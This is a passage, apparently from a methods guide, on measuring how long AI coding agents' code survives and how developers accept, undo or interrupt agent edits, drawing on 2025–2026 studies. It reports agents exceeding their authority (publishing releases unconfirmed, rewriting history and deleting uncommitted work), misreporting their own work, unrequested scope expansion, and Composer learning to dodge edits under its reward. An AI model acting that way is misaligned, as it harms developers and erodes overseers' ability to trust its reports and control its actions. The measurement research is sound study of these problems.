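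The *hazard* at a given moment is the rate at which lines that have lasted until then change. The *hazard ratio* is the agent hazard divided by the human hazard, so a ratio above 1 means that agent lines change sooner than human lines. If the ratio stays constant over time, agent survival equals human survival raised to the power of the ratio. For example, if 80 percent of human lines last 90 days, a ratio of 1.11 implies that 78 percent of agent lines do, and a ratio of 1.5 implies 72 percent. *Cox regression*, the usual way to estimate the ratio, can be set to compare each line only with others in the same repository.

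A rewritten line no longer exists in its original form, so nobody can delete it. If an analyst studying only deletion keeps rewritten lines in the pool of lines that could still be deleted, anything that makes rewriting more likely will seem to protect code from deletion. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) traces spurious protective effects to this mistake.

### Why the published results disagree

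Much of the concern that AI code is short-lived comes from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. GitClear (2024) examined 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn within two weeks was rising. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines through 2024. Both reports track overall trends during a period when AI use was spreading, so they can't show whether AI wrote the short-lived lines.

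GitClear's latest report, produced with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. A quarter of all commits were AI-assisted, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that churn had increased "only somewhat".

A separate GitClear study from January 2026 shows why totals can mislead. According to GitClear's *AI Research Background*, which summarises the study, heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. Suppose a non-user writes 90 lines that last and 10 that don't, a churn rate of 10 percent. A heavy user would then write 360 to 900 lines that last and 90 that don't, a churn rate of between 9 and 20 percent. Nine times as much churn may therefore mean almost no change in the rate. The study also includes the caveat that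 AI tools may attract developers who were already highly productive.

Dividing by pull request size can also create a difference. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan counted the commits that touched each pull request's most-changed file within 90 days of the merge, then divided by the number of lines the pull request had changed. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Copilot and Cursor were also below the human level, while Codex and Devin were close to it. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 2.5 follow-up commits for Claude Code and 2.8 for people. The raw counts differed only negligibly, so nearly all of the tenfold gap comes from the size of the pull requests.

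Popescu and colleagues reached a less favorable result for agents, using their pull requests from summer 2025. They took the first commit of each pull request and checked whether all its added lines were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits passed this test more often than any agent's commits, though the differences were small. Large commits are less likely to pass. If every line independently has a 1 percent chance of changing, a 10-line commit stays intact 90 percent of the time and a 100-line commit 37 percent of the time. Agents also did most of their work in repositories with very few stars, where code may change at a different pace.

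*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) tracked whole functions and classes from AIDev's pull requests, which end in mid-2025. Later commits removed 7.33 percent of the 7,338 written by agents and 4.10 percent of the 8,089 written by people. The median time to removal was 3 days for agent code and 34 days for human code.

Those medians cover only the functions and classes that disappeared, so they don't measure how long typical agent code lasts. Suppose there are two groups of 100 functions. The first loses 5 on day 3, and the second loses 5 on day 3 and 20 more on day 34. The median time to removal is 3 days for the first group and 34 for the second, even though the first always has at least as many functions left. The 7.33 and 4.10 percent rates avoid this problem, but Pham and Ghaleb measure from the commit, so the rates can include functions that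 a reviewer cut before the merge.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) made the most careful of these comparisons. It tracked every line added in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and compared agent and human lines within each repository. It found no clear difference, with a hazard ratio of 1.11 and a 95 percent interval from 0.85 to 1.45. In the raw counts, 75.8 percent of agent lines survived, compared with 65.6 percent of human lines, partly because agent lines were younger on average and had less time to change.

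Projects vary widely around this average. Xia and Miller found that agent code survived less well, relative to human code, in projects that merged more work without review. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with a hazard ratio about 6 percent higher.

They also classified the commits that changed each line. Agent lines received corrective changes at 1.49 times the rate of human lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12), mostly because of bug fixes. The absolute gap is small. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines.

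### One dataset analysed 88 ways

These studies differ in both data and method, so their disagreement could come from either. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, published in November 2026, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab kept the data fixed and varied the method. They used 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 AIDev repositories. The pull requests were merged before August 2025, and the researchers followed the lines until the end of that year, so every line had at least five months to change.

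*Will It Survive?* (2026), by the same three researchers, had already studied these lines. Agent lines lasted longer than human lines in the same repositories when each pull request was counted once (hazard ratio 0.83), but the difference was not significant when each line was counted once.

For the new study, they split the agents into a "human-supervised" group of Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and a "fully autonomous" group containing only Devin. They ran 44 analyses for each group, varying how they tracked lines, chose files, counted units, defined a modification and selected the human comparison. The table shows how many analyses found that agent code lasted longer than human code, showed no significant difference, or changed sooner.

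| Agent group | Compared with human code | Longer / no difference / sooner, allowing for shared repositories | Longer / no difference / sooner, treating lines as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | In all repositories | 13 / 9 / 0 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Supervised | In the same repositories | 11 / 10 / 1 | 21 / 0 / 1 |
| Devin | In all repositories | 1 / 18 / 3 | 5 / 2 / 15 |
| Devin | In the same repositories | 0 / 22 / 0 | 11 / 4 / 7 |

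For the supervised agents, 42 of the 44 hazard ratios were below 1, and the advantage over human code was significant in 24 analyses. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times and repeated the analyses. Fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced as many results in the agents' favor.

Copilot accounts for most of that advantage. Its hazard ratio in shared repositories was 0.65 (interval 0.46 to 0.95), while the intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1. The result is weak evidence about supervision, because AIDev doesn't record how closely anyone supervised an agent and because Copilot's coding agent takes whole tasks and opens pull requests from its own account, much as Devin does.

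A researcher using a defensible method could have reported any of the three results for Devin. None of them is much evidence about the current product, because Devin opened pull requests in only 6 of the 215 repositories between January and June 2026.

### Counting by line or by pull request

An invented example shows how much the unit of measurement can matter. An agent makes one 1,000-line change, of which people later rewrite 500 lines, and nine 10-line changes that nobody touches. People make ten 100-line changes, and 20 lines of each are later rewritten.

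| | Share of all lines rewritten | Average share rewritten per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 500 ÷ 1,090 = 46% | (50% + 9 × 0%) ÷ 10 = 5% |
| People | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 20% |

The agent does much worse by line and much better by pull request. Counting by line suits estimating how much code a project will have to rework, while averaging by pull request is better for judging how a typical contribution turns out.

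In the real data, one very large change made Devin look better. A single pull request to a PDF library contained 36,537 lines, 41.7 percent of Devin's total, and only 4.8 percent of the lines in that pull request changed. Devin's hazard ratio across repositories was 0.90 when the unit counted was the line, 1.19 when it was the pull request, and 1.56 when it was the block of consecutive lines. Only the last estimate was statistically significant. The supervised agents' lines were spread over more pull requests, and their ratio stayed below 1 with all three units.

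The same pull request explains why a longer observation period seemed to raise Devin's ratio by line. When Rahman and colleagues required at least eight months of follow-up, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. That requirement removed 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the giant one. The remaining 270 had almost the same ratio, 1.72, when followed for only five months, so the rise doesn't show that Devin's code deteriorates with age.

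### Deciding which lines count and when they have changed

Projects often store third-party libraries and automatically generated files alongside their own code. Regenerating such a file can replace thousands of lines at once. With these files included, both agent groups had hazard ratios just under 0.4 across repositories, which made agent code appear to survive much better than human code. Excluding them raised both ratios to about 0.9. Human pull requests contained 96 percent of the third-party and generated lines, most of them in one bundled file.

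Tracking lines by position causes a different error. If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it moves down, and a program that checks line numbers may record all of them as modified. Rahman and colleagues compared this method with tracking by identity, which follows each line through moves and renames. For the same human-written lines, tracking by position recorded 64.5 percent as changed, while tracking by identity recorded 29.0 percent. A manual check confirmed 36 percent of the changes recorded by position and 99 percent of those recorded by identity.

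Even a real edit may be trivial. In one project, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" was the first to modify 128 of Devin's lines. Only 17 of those edits changed the structure of the code, and the rest changed names, values or formatting. Counting only structural changes lowered the supervised agents' hazard ratio within repositories from 0.81 to 0.72 and made it statistically significant. It never altered the result for Devin.

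### Comparing like with like and allowing for shared repositories

Devin's code appeared in 31 of the 215 repositories, and those repositories had more contributors than the rest. Comparing its code with human code from all the repositories therefore partly compares different kinds of project. When Rahman and colleagues repeated Popescu and colleagues' comparison on their own data, 88.6 percent of Devin's lines, 81.8 percent of Claude Code's and 91.7 percent of human lines were intact after three weeks. Within the same repositories, only Copilot's code differed significantly from human code, and it lasted longer. The differences in Kraishan's measure also disappeared once the analysis accounted for the repository.

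Comparisons within repositories can use only repositories that contain both agent and human code. Devin had 31 of these, so the study could reliably detect a difference only if the hazard for Devin's code were less than a third or more than three times that for human code. With such limited data, Devin's code could still be considerably more or less durable than people's, even though the study found "no difference".

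How uncertainty was calculated affected Devin's results most. One commit can change hundreds of lines, so those lines aren't independent observations. *Clustering* the standard errors by repository accounts for this. With clustering, the interval for Devin's hazard ratio of 0.90 ran from 0.43 to 1.89, too wide to show whether its code lasts longer. Treating the lines as independent narrowed the interval to 0.88 to 0.91, which would look like firm evidence that it does. In the comparisons across all repositories, 15 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner without clustering, but only 3 did with it, no more than shuffled labels produced.

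### Why lines change and who changes them

The PHP commit also shows how keywords can mislabel the purpose of a change. Keyword rules classify it as a bug fix because its title begins with "fix", but it only restyles the code. Rahman and colleagues compared such rules with three language models on 618 commits that one researcher had labelled by hand. Agreement with the hand labels (kappa) was 0.38 for the keyword rules and 0.69 to 0.71 for the models. A second person labelled a subset of the commits and agreed with the first about as well as the models did, with a kappa of 0.68.

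Xia and Miller's hazard ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes may depend on how the changes were labelled. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with keyword-first labels and 1.37 with labels from language models, and neither was statistically significant. Xia and Miller's classifier combined rules with a language model and had a kappa of 0.94 on 100 hand-labelled commits, so it was probably much more accurate than simple keywords. Their estimate remains the better one for recent code, but its interval begins only just above 1, and a modest number of wrong labels could remove the effect.

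Studies also disagree about who changes agent code after it is merged. Rahman and colleagues report that Sawada and colleagues found people did about 83 percent of the maintenance on agent-created files. Rahman and colleagues' own count is similar, with people making 87.7 percent of the commits that modified agent code. In Xia and Miller's count, however, agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines. Xia and Miller selected projects with sustained agent use and followed them into 2026, which probably explains much of the gap. They also count a commit as an agent's if it credits one as co-author, but applying that rule to Rahman and colleagues' data lowers the human share only from 87.7 to 83.7 percent.

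### The checklist

Rahman and colleagues made ten recommendations, based on their results, for measuring how long agent code survives. Whether agent code appeared to last longer depended most on the choices about files and weighting, the comparison group, standard errors and the observation window.

| Choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Line tracking | Follow each line through moves and renames, confirm every change in the diff, and repeat the analysis with a second tracker |
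| Files and weighting | Remove third-party and generated files, keep every line of each pull request, and report results by line and by pull request, with the share of lines in the largest ones |
| Definition of a modification | Report edits, deleted lines, deleted files and whitespace changes separately, and repeat the analysis with structural changes only |
| Purpose of a change | Prefer language models to keyword rules, test them against hand labels for each group, correct for their errors, and label by hand the commits on which models disagree |
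| Comparison | Compare code within repositories, and report how many contribute and how small a difference the study could detect |
| Standard errors | Cluster by repository, and test the full set of analyses against shuffled labels |
| Observation window | State the follow-up period and which pull requests it admits, and try a longer one |
| Who made the change | State the unit, the period and the rule for identifying agents, and report separately how often an agent changes its own code |
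| Change over time | Check whether the hazard ratio is constant, and if not, report it by period, using periods fixed in advance or tested on other repositories |
| Reporting | Publish the results of all reasonable combinations of choices |

The recommendation about time matters because early and late results can differ. Thirty days after the merge, 88.8 percent of the supervised agents' lines were intact, compared with 90.4 percent of human lines, but after about two months a larger share of the agents' lines was intact. Even five months is short. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* followed lines through their rewrites and found that it took three years for half of them to be deleted.

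### What survival can tell about scope

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing example adds an unrequested logging module that nobody edits again, so all its lines survive. The requested repair to `parse_date` is in a busy file, and a colleague rewrites it a month later when the project adopts a new date library. The unrequested module then scores higher on line survival than the requested repair. Like SZZ, line survival also fails to detect the half fix, because the later repair of `parse_datetime` leaves the agent's lines intact.

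Overreach can even raise the survival rate of an agent's code. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 requested lines, of which 250 later change, and 200 unneeded lines in files that rarely change, of which 10 change. Its churn is 260 ÷ 1,200, or 21.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for the requested lines alone. Rahman and colleagues' data suggest that this could happen in practice. Lines in files that the pull request created changed at 0.57 times the rate of other lines, and supervised agents put more of their code in new files than people did. After an adjustment for this, the supervised agents' hazard ratio was still lower, but the difference was statistically significant only for structural changes.

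Deletions are somewhat better evidence of overreach than rewrites, since a deleted line may never have been needed. Multiplying the share of lines that changed by the share of those changes that were deletions gives a deletion rate of about 7 percent for supervised agents, 8 percent for Devin and 10 percent for people. By this measure, projects do not appear to discard agent code more often than human code, but the comparison is across different repositories and includes files deleted because a feature was no longer wanted.

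An analyst studying scope can use survival data to find deletions worth reading. The most promising are those where a commit soon after the merge removes part of an agent's change without replacing it and leaves the requested work intact.

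## Reading acceptance, rejection and undo events in interactive coding tools

Developers discard much of an agent's code within minutes, long before a merge. They do so in an editor or terminal, where only the tool can record the decision. These records are attractive for studying scope because many of them include the developer's request.

### What a tool can log before a commit

An interactive agent works in *turns*. A turn starts with a message from the developer and ends when the agent finishes or the developer stops it. The table shows what a tool could log if the developer in the date-parsing example used an interactive agent.

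| Event | In the date-parsing example | Bearing on scope |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed edit | The agent changes `parse_date` and the logging module | None until someone compares it with the request |
| Partial acceptance | The developer keeps the date repair and refuses the logging changes | Overreach, unless the refused code was merely bad |
| Undo | The developer reverses the agent's last edit | Neither by itself |
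| Restored checkpoint | The developer returns every file to a copy saved before the turn | Neither by itself, since the good repair goes too |
| Interruption | The developer stops the agent as it opens the logging module | Overreach, if the next message objects to extra work |
| Follow-up message | "`parse_datetime` has the same bug" | Underreach, if the request covered both functions |
| Commit | Only the date repair goes into the project's history | Overreach, weakly: the developer left some edits out |

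The order of events often matters more than any single event. If a developer undoes an edit and then repeats the request, adding "leave the logging alone", the agent probably overreached, but if she moves on to another task after the undo, her reason is unknown. Analysts should therefore keep the events in sequence, along with the messages between them.

### Why accept clicks are weak evidence

An autocomplete tool shows a suggestion and waits for the developer to press a key, whereas agents usually write straight to the files. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent has no "suggest then accept" step, and gives a sample record with 345 agent edits, 2,342 added lines and no acceptances. Dividing acceptances by edits gives a rate of 0 percent and treating every applied line as accepted gives 100 percent, but neither rate reflects a decision by the developer.

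Click data is ambiguous even where it exists. When a developer copies code from a chat panel, GitHub counts it as an acceptance if they use the Copy button but not if they use the keyboard shortcut, so two developers who copy the same code can have different acceptance rates.

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code can export an activity log to the organisation that uses it. The log records an "accept" or "reject" for each action and whether the decision came from the user, a configuration setting or an automated script. Suppose a log has 1,000 decisions, of which settings accepted 900 and people made the other 100, rejecting 20. The rejection rate is 2 percent of all decisions but 20 percent of those made by people. The second rate is more useful, though it covers only people who still ask to be consulted.

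According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25 percent of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Users who see the prompts approve 97 percent of them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. However, users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan sets out the whole job rather than a single action, so the user can compare it with what she asked for. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to make an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans, so later logs will contain fewer human approvals.

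Acceptance also depends heavily on the developer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 autocomplete suggestions at a large technology company in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*. The logs include how much of each suggestion the developer accepted and any changes made before the next suggestion, so they capture partial acceptance. The two most important predictors of acceptance were the editor's version, which tends to track the underlying model's version, and the developer's past acceptance rate. If a tool gains users who accept almost everything, its acceptance rate can rise even if its suggestions don't change.

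Metric definitions also change. Until July 2026, Copilot's command-line tool always reported zero suggested lines, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026). The same update stopped newer versions from counting some edits twice, once as suggested and once as accepted. On a chart that spans that month, these corrections could look like a change in behavior.

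### How much agent code reaches a commit

Comparing what the agent wrote with what the developer committed avoids relying on clicks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on the largest public collection of coding-agent sessions. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million agent actions. The developers had all installed Entire's logging tool and chosen to publish their sessions. About 69 percent of the sessions used Claude Code.

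To find out what happened to each line, the researchers replayed the agent's edits in order and marked every line as either old or written by the agent. They then compared the result with the commit and computed two rates:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines present when the agent finished

Suppose the agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has written 120 lines, of which 100 remain. If the developer deletes 34 and commits 66, the coding efficiency is 55 percent (66 of 120) and the survival rate is 66 percent (66 of 100). Coding efficiency is lower because it includes the 20 lines that the agent wrote and then replaced, which the survival rate leaves out.

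In the real data, coding efficiency was 59.4 percent and the survival rate was 65.4 percent. The next table shows what happened to all the lines the agents wrote. In "vibe coding" sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, and in "collaborative" sessions it wrote a smaller share. The share of human overwrites is 100 percent minus the other three shares.

| Sessions | Committed | Rewritten by the agent | Overwritten by a person | Deleted by a person |
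|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.4% | 8.1% | 2.7% | 29.8% |
| Collaborative | 55.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 31.7% |
| Vibe coding | 65.0% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 26.7% |

People deleted about eleven times as many agent lines as they overwrote. In a hand check of 100 deletions, the code was discarded entirely in 92, reappeared in the commit with few changes in four, and had some similarity to the committed code in four. The agent's rewrites also depended on the user, because they typically followed a complaint.

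Like cuts made during review, these deletions don't measure the rate of overreach. Some of the deleted lines may come from temporary scripts that helped the agent find a bug and were never meant for the project. Baumann and colleagues did not sort the deletions by reason, though their data would allow it because the request and the deleted code are in the same record.

The coding efficiency of 59.4 percent is probably too high for agent use in general. When a user abandons everything the agent did, there is no commit and the session never enters the dataset. If such sessions held a tenth of all agent code, coding efficiency would be 53.5 percent. The breakdown also excludes the quarter of sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, though the agent may have written code in some of those sessions that nobody kept. The researchers could match lines to commits unambiguously in only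 47.7 percent of sessions.

The sample is biased because it consists of early adopters working in public. About 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

### Why an earlier release had 44 percent

The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions and a coding efficiency of 44.3 percent. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* still uses the 44.3 percent figure, alongside the newer count of 18,000 sessions.

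According to an appendix to the current paper, the number of repositories in the sample grew from 205 to 707 between the releases, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85 to 68.8 percent. The appendix doesn't attribute the rise in efficiency to either change or to anything else.

If the sessions contributed equal amounts of code and the older ones kept their original efficiency, the newer 12,000 would need an efficiency of about 67 percent to bring the overall figure to 59.4 percent. Vibe coding rose from under 20 percent of sessions in February to over 50 percent recently, but this can't explain the whole 15.1-point increase in efficiency. At the current rates, even a complete switch from collaborative to vibe coding would add only 9.1 points. Better models, different users and different agents could plausibly explain the rest, so an analyst should not present the two releases as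 a trend in agent quality.

### When high retention may mean less scrutiny

Vibe coding has the highest retention in SWE-chat, at 65.0 percent. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have written more suitable code in these sessions, or the users may have checked it less carefully.

Their security results suggest that checking is at least part of the explanation. They ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for those written by people alone. The evidence is indirect, because a third of the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts, and the tasks differed.

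A session's group also depends partly on its outcome. If a developer replaces enough of the agent's code by hand, the agent's share drops below 99 percent and the session is classified as collaborative. The vibe coding group therefore necessarily contains few sessions with extensive manual repairs.

Retention rates, like code survival after a merge, can miss scope failures, because an unrequested logging module that nobody reads has a retention rate of 100 percent.

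### Pushback and interruptions

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 percent. SWE-chat divides pushback into corrections, rejections of the agent's work, and reports that something is broken.

Pushback occurs in half of all turns, but it includes new requests as well as complaints, so this figure is not a failure rate. The labelling instructions count a message such as "actually, let's do X instead" as a correction.

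The labels are also uncertain. A small language model assigned them, and it matched 79 of 100 hand-labelled messages when separating pushback from everything else. Two people agreed on 94 percent of a similar set. If the model's errors all went in one direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 67 percent when the observed rate is 46 percent. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

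Individual interruptions can be very informative. In one session, a user asked the agent to update a README file, which describes a project to newcomers, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The eventual commit might not show that the agent had started with work nobody requested.

Users also tend to interrupt when the agent finishes planning and is about to start work. The action that ends Claude Code's planning stage accounts for 0.1 percent of all agent actions but 14.7 percent of the last actions before an interruption. Together with the 39 percent of plans that users reject, this suggests that people do much of their scope control before the agent writes any code. If a developer removes "rewrite the logging module" from a plan, the tool records no rejected edit or deleted line, but an analyst with access to the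 session can compare the rejected plan with the one the agent carried out.

Interruption rates also depend on how experienced the user is. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. A rise in interruptions could therefore mean that users have become more experienced.

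### Overreach among 16,118 misalignment episodes

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct count of scope complaints in live sessions. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dated September 2024 to April 2026. Most come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories to a project's files, and 5,785 come from the first release of SWE-chat, so this study and the SWE-chat study are not fully independent.

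A language model read each session and extracted *misalignment episodes*, in which the agent departed from the developer's instructions or intentions and the developer objected. A second pass discarded records that the quoted messages didn't support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two annotators checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine. The model then labelled the symptoms:

| Symptom | Share of episodes | In editors | In terminals | Bearing on scope |
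|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated a stated constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | Either, depending on the constraint |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | Either or neither |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | Can hide underreach |
| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | Neither |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | Neither |
| Self-initiated overreach | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | Overreach |
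| Badly executed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | Neither |

These are shares of episodes, not sessions, and they add up to more than 100 percent because 30 percent of episodes have more than one label. The 10.2 percent corresponds to about 1,640 episodes of overreach. Even if each occurred in a different session, at most 8 percent of sessions would contain one.

Tang and colleagues describe two common patterns of overreach. In one, the agent expands a narrow task by adding infrastructure or changing the program's structure without being asked. In the other, it treats a question as permission to edit. For example, when one developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent took the question as a complaint and changed the document's proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. In 39 percent of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misread the developer's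 intent, as it did here.

The 10.2 percent excludes some overreach that was labeled as something else. For example, a developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent produced a full migration procedure. Tang and colleagues cite this as a violated constraint because the developer had stated the limit, but the extra work was also outside the request. Underreach has no label of its own. An agent that skips a required step has violated a constraint, and if it then claims to have finished, it has also misreported its work.

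The study excludes overreach that drew no objection. Its second pass discarded about 2,060 records because the agent had taken an unrequested action but the developer expressed no dissatisfaction. That is more than the number of overreach episodes the study kept. Some of the discarded actions may have been necessary or welcome, so they can't all be counted as overreach. However, an analyst whose definition of scope doesn't depend on the developer's reaction would want to read these records.

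### What the episodes cost and how they changed

In 90.5 percent of the episodes, the only visible harm was wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of these the agent exceeded its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. The division between minor and serious harm is the least reliable part of the study, since the model's severity labels matched the human ones only 64 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for symptoms.

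The logs show how an episode ended in only 9.3 percent of cases. In 91.5 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers took over the work in 5.5 percent of the visible resolutions overall, but in 13.3 percent of those involving overreach. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing what to roll back. If so, some developers probably click it without writing anything, and the study misses those cases.

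Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Overreach also fell as a share of episodes, so complaints about it became rarer per message. The decline in overreach's share was not statistically significant among terminal sessions alone.

Violated constraints grew as a share of episodes, but they did not necessarily become more frequent. For example, if episodes fall from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while the share with violated constraints rises from 30 to 45 percent, violations still fall from 3.0 to 2.7 per 100 messages. The mix of tools and users also changed over the period, so better models are only one possible explanation for the trends.

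### Corrections that developers make by hand

A study of messages can't detect a developer who fixes the code without comment. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* examines these silent corrections, using 53,614 edits by 1,141 developers to code they had accepted from an autocomplete tool. A language model sorted snapshots of the edited code by the purpose of the change:

| Purpose of the edit | Share of snapshots |
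|---|---|
| Change what the code does | 56% |
| Improve its quality | 14% |
| Customise names, values or text | 10% |
| Remove the completion | 9% |

These are shares of snapshots rather than completions. The median completion has four snapshots and one has 424, so the few completions that developers kept revising have a large effect on the shares. Removal is much more common when counted by completion. Developers had accepted all of the completions, but they abandoned 31 percent within 15 minutes, and 21 percent of first edits removed the suggested code.

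The 56 percent includes added functions and logic, but it can't be used to estimate underreach because a completion has no written request to compare it with, and the developer may simply have continued programming. Completions are also much smaller than an agent's changes, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

The same paper cites a study of about 1,000 Google developers who asked an AI assistant for edits in plain language. After accepting an edit, they changed the code by hand 62 percent of the time and sent another request 12 percent of the time. Some of the manual changes were probably new work rather than corrections. Still, if developers treat agents similarly, most corrections never appear in a conversation, and Tang and colleagues' episodes are a small and uneven sample of them. Slips that take seconds to fix by hand are the most likely to be missing.

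### Retention measures inside the tools

Tool makers can observe manual edits, undos and deletions across all their users, but publish very little about these events. Zed releases weekly figures on sessions, turns and response times for the agents in its editor, and cautions that session and turn counts do not measure the quality of the results. No major tool maker appears to publish regular rates of undo or restored checkpoints.

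Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* defines Cursor's "Keep Rate" as the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals, but gives no actual rates. Cursor also has a language model read each user's reply to judge whether the user was satisfied. Combining the two measures makes sense because Keep Rate captures corrections users make without comment, while the replies can capture complaints about missing work.

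In one experiment, Cursor compared versions of its Composer model on live users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits persisted 2.28 percent more often with the improved version, while dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The size of the improvement is hard to judge without the starting rates or the number of users. The results also don't show whether the agent stayed closer to its instructions or just wrote better code.

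A retention measure can give a higher score to an agent that underreaches. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair `parse_date` and one other function. If the agent repairs only `parse_date` in five lines and she keeps them all, retention is 100 percent. If it repairs both functions in ten lines and she rewrites two of those lines, retention is 80 percent, although the agent did more of what she asked.

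Cursor had a version of this problem while training Composer on signals from live use. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some of those questions may have been useful, but Jackson and colleagues found that the rate of editing fell steeply if this behaviour was left unchecked. They noticed the problem because they were tracking how often the model made edits, and they changed the reward.

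## Correcting for which tasks people give to agents

All the records discussed so far, from merges to retention in an editor, come from tasks that developers chose to give to an agent, and they don't choose these tasks at random. If they delegate the jobs they expect to go well, an agent can have a good record partly because it was given those jobs. The same choice changes the human baseline, because people do the remaining work themselves.

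### The filters before a dataset

A task passes several filters before it becomes a pull request in a dataset. Each filter probably biases the data in the direction given below, though some of these directions could reverse in a particular project.

| Filter | Effect on the acceptance rate | Effect on the scope-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone judges the task suitable for an agent | Up, unless the task is an experiment | Down, because clear and bounded tasks pass |
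| The developer chooses a tool | Up for each tool on the work it suits | Varies by tool |
| The developer writes the request | Up if the request is precise | Down, though the remaining failures are easier to recognise |
| The developer discards poor attempts in private | Up | Down, probably more for overreach than for underreach |
| The developer submits the rest | Up if she can merge her own work, down if she is a stranger to the project | Fewer recorded failures if nobody else reviews the change |
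| The project allows such submissions | Up if the strictest projects drop out | Fewer recorded complaints |

In Microsoft's account of using Copilot in `dotnet/runtime`, maintainers kept open-ended work for themselves, were cautious about assigning C++ code, and often avoided assigning Windows-specific code because the agent ran on Linux and couldn't test it. Microsoft warns that success rates for the runtime's core look "deceptively high" because they come from a few carefully selected tasks.

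Some delegated tasks are experiments, which lower the acceptance rate. In one case, an engineer gave Copilot an issue proposing that the .NET parser reject a regular-expression syntax it had always accepted. Copilot made the change competently, but the tests it had to alter showed that the old behavior was deliberate. The engineer closed both the pull request and the issue. An acceptance rate counts this as a failure, although Copilot did what he asked.

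The wording of a request affects how easily an analyst can recognise a scope failure. When the same engineer asked Copilot to remove two obsolete constants, it searched only part of the repository until he told it to search the rest. This was clearly underreach, because the goal was explicit. When maintainers asked for "comprehensive tests", Copilot wrote redundant ones that reviewers had to remove. These tests are much harder to call overreach, since the request invited them.

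Private discards raise Codex's acceptance rate more than Copilot's, since Copilot's drafts are often public from the start. For this reason, LogicStar, which tracks agents' pull requests, advises great caution in using merge rates to judge agents. lukehoban, an engineer who works on coding agents at GitHub, makes the same point in a Hacker News comment, *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*. He has an interest in the comparison, but the argument doesn't depend on his being impartial. A developer who glances at a diff will also notice an unrequested logging module more easily than a missing repair, so private screening probably removes more overreach than underreach.

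### Acceptance by type of task

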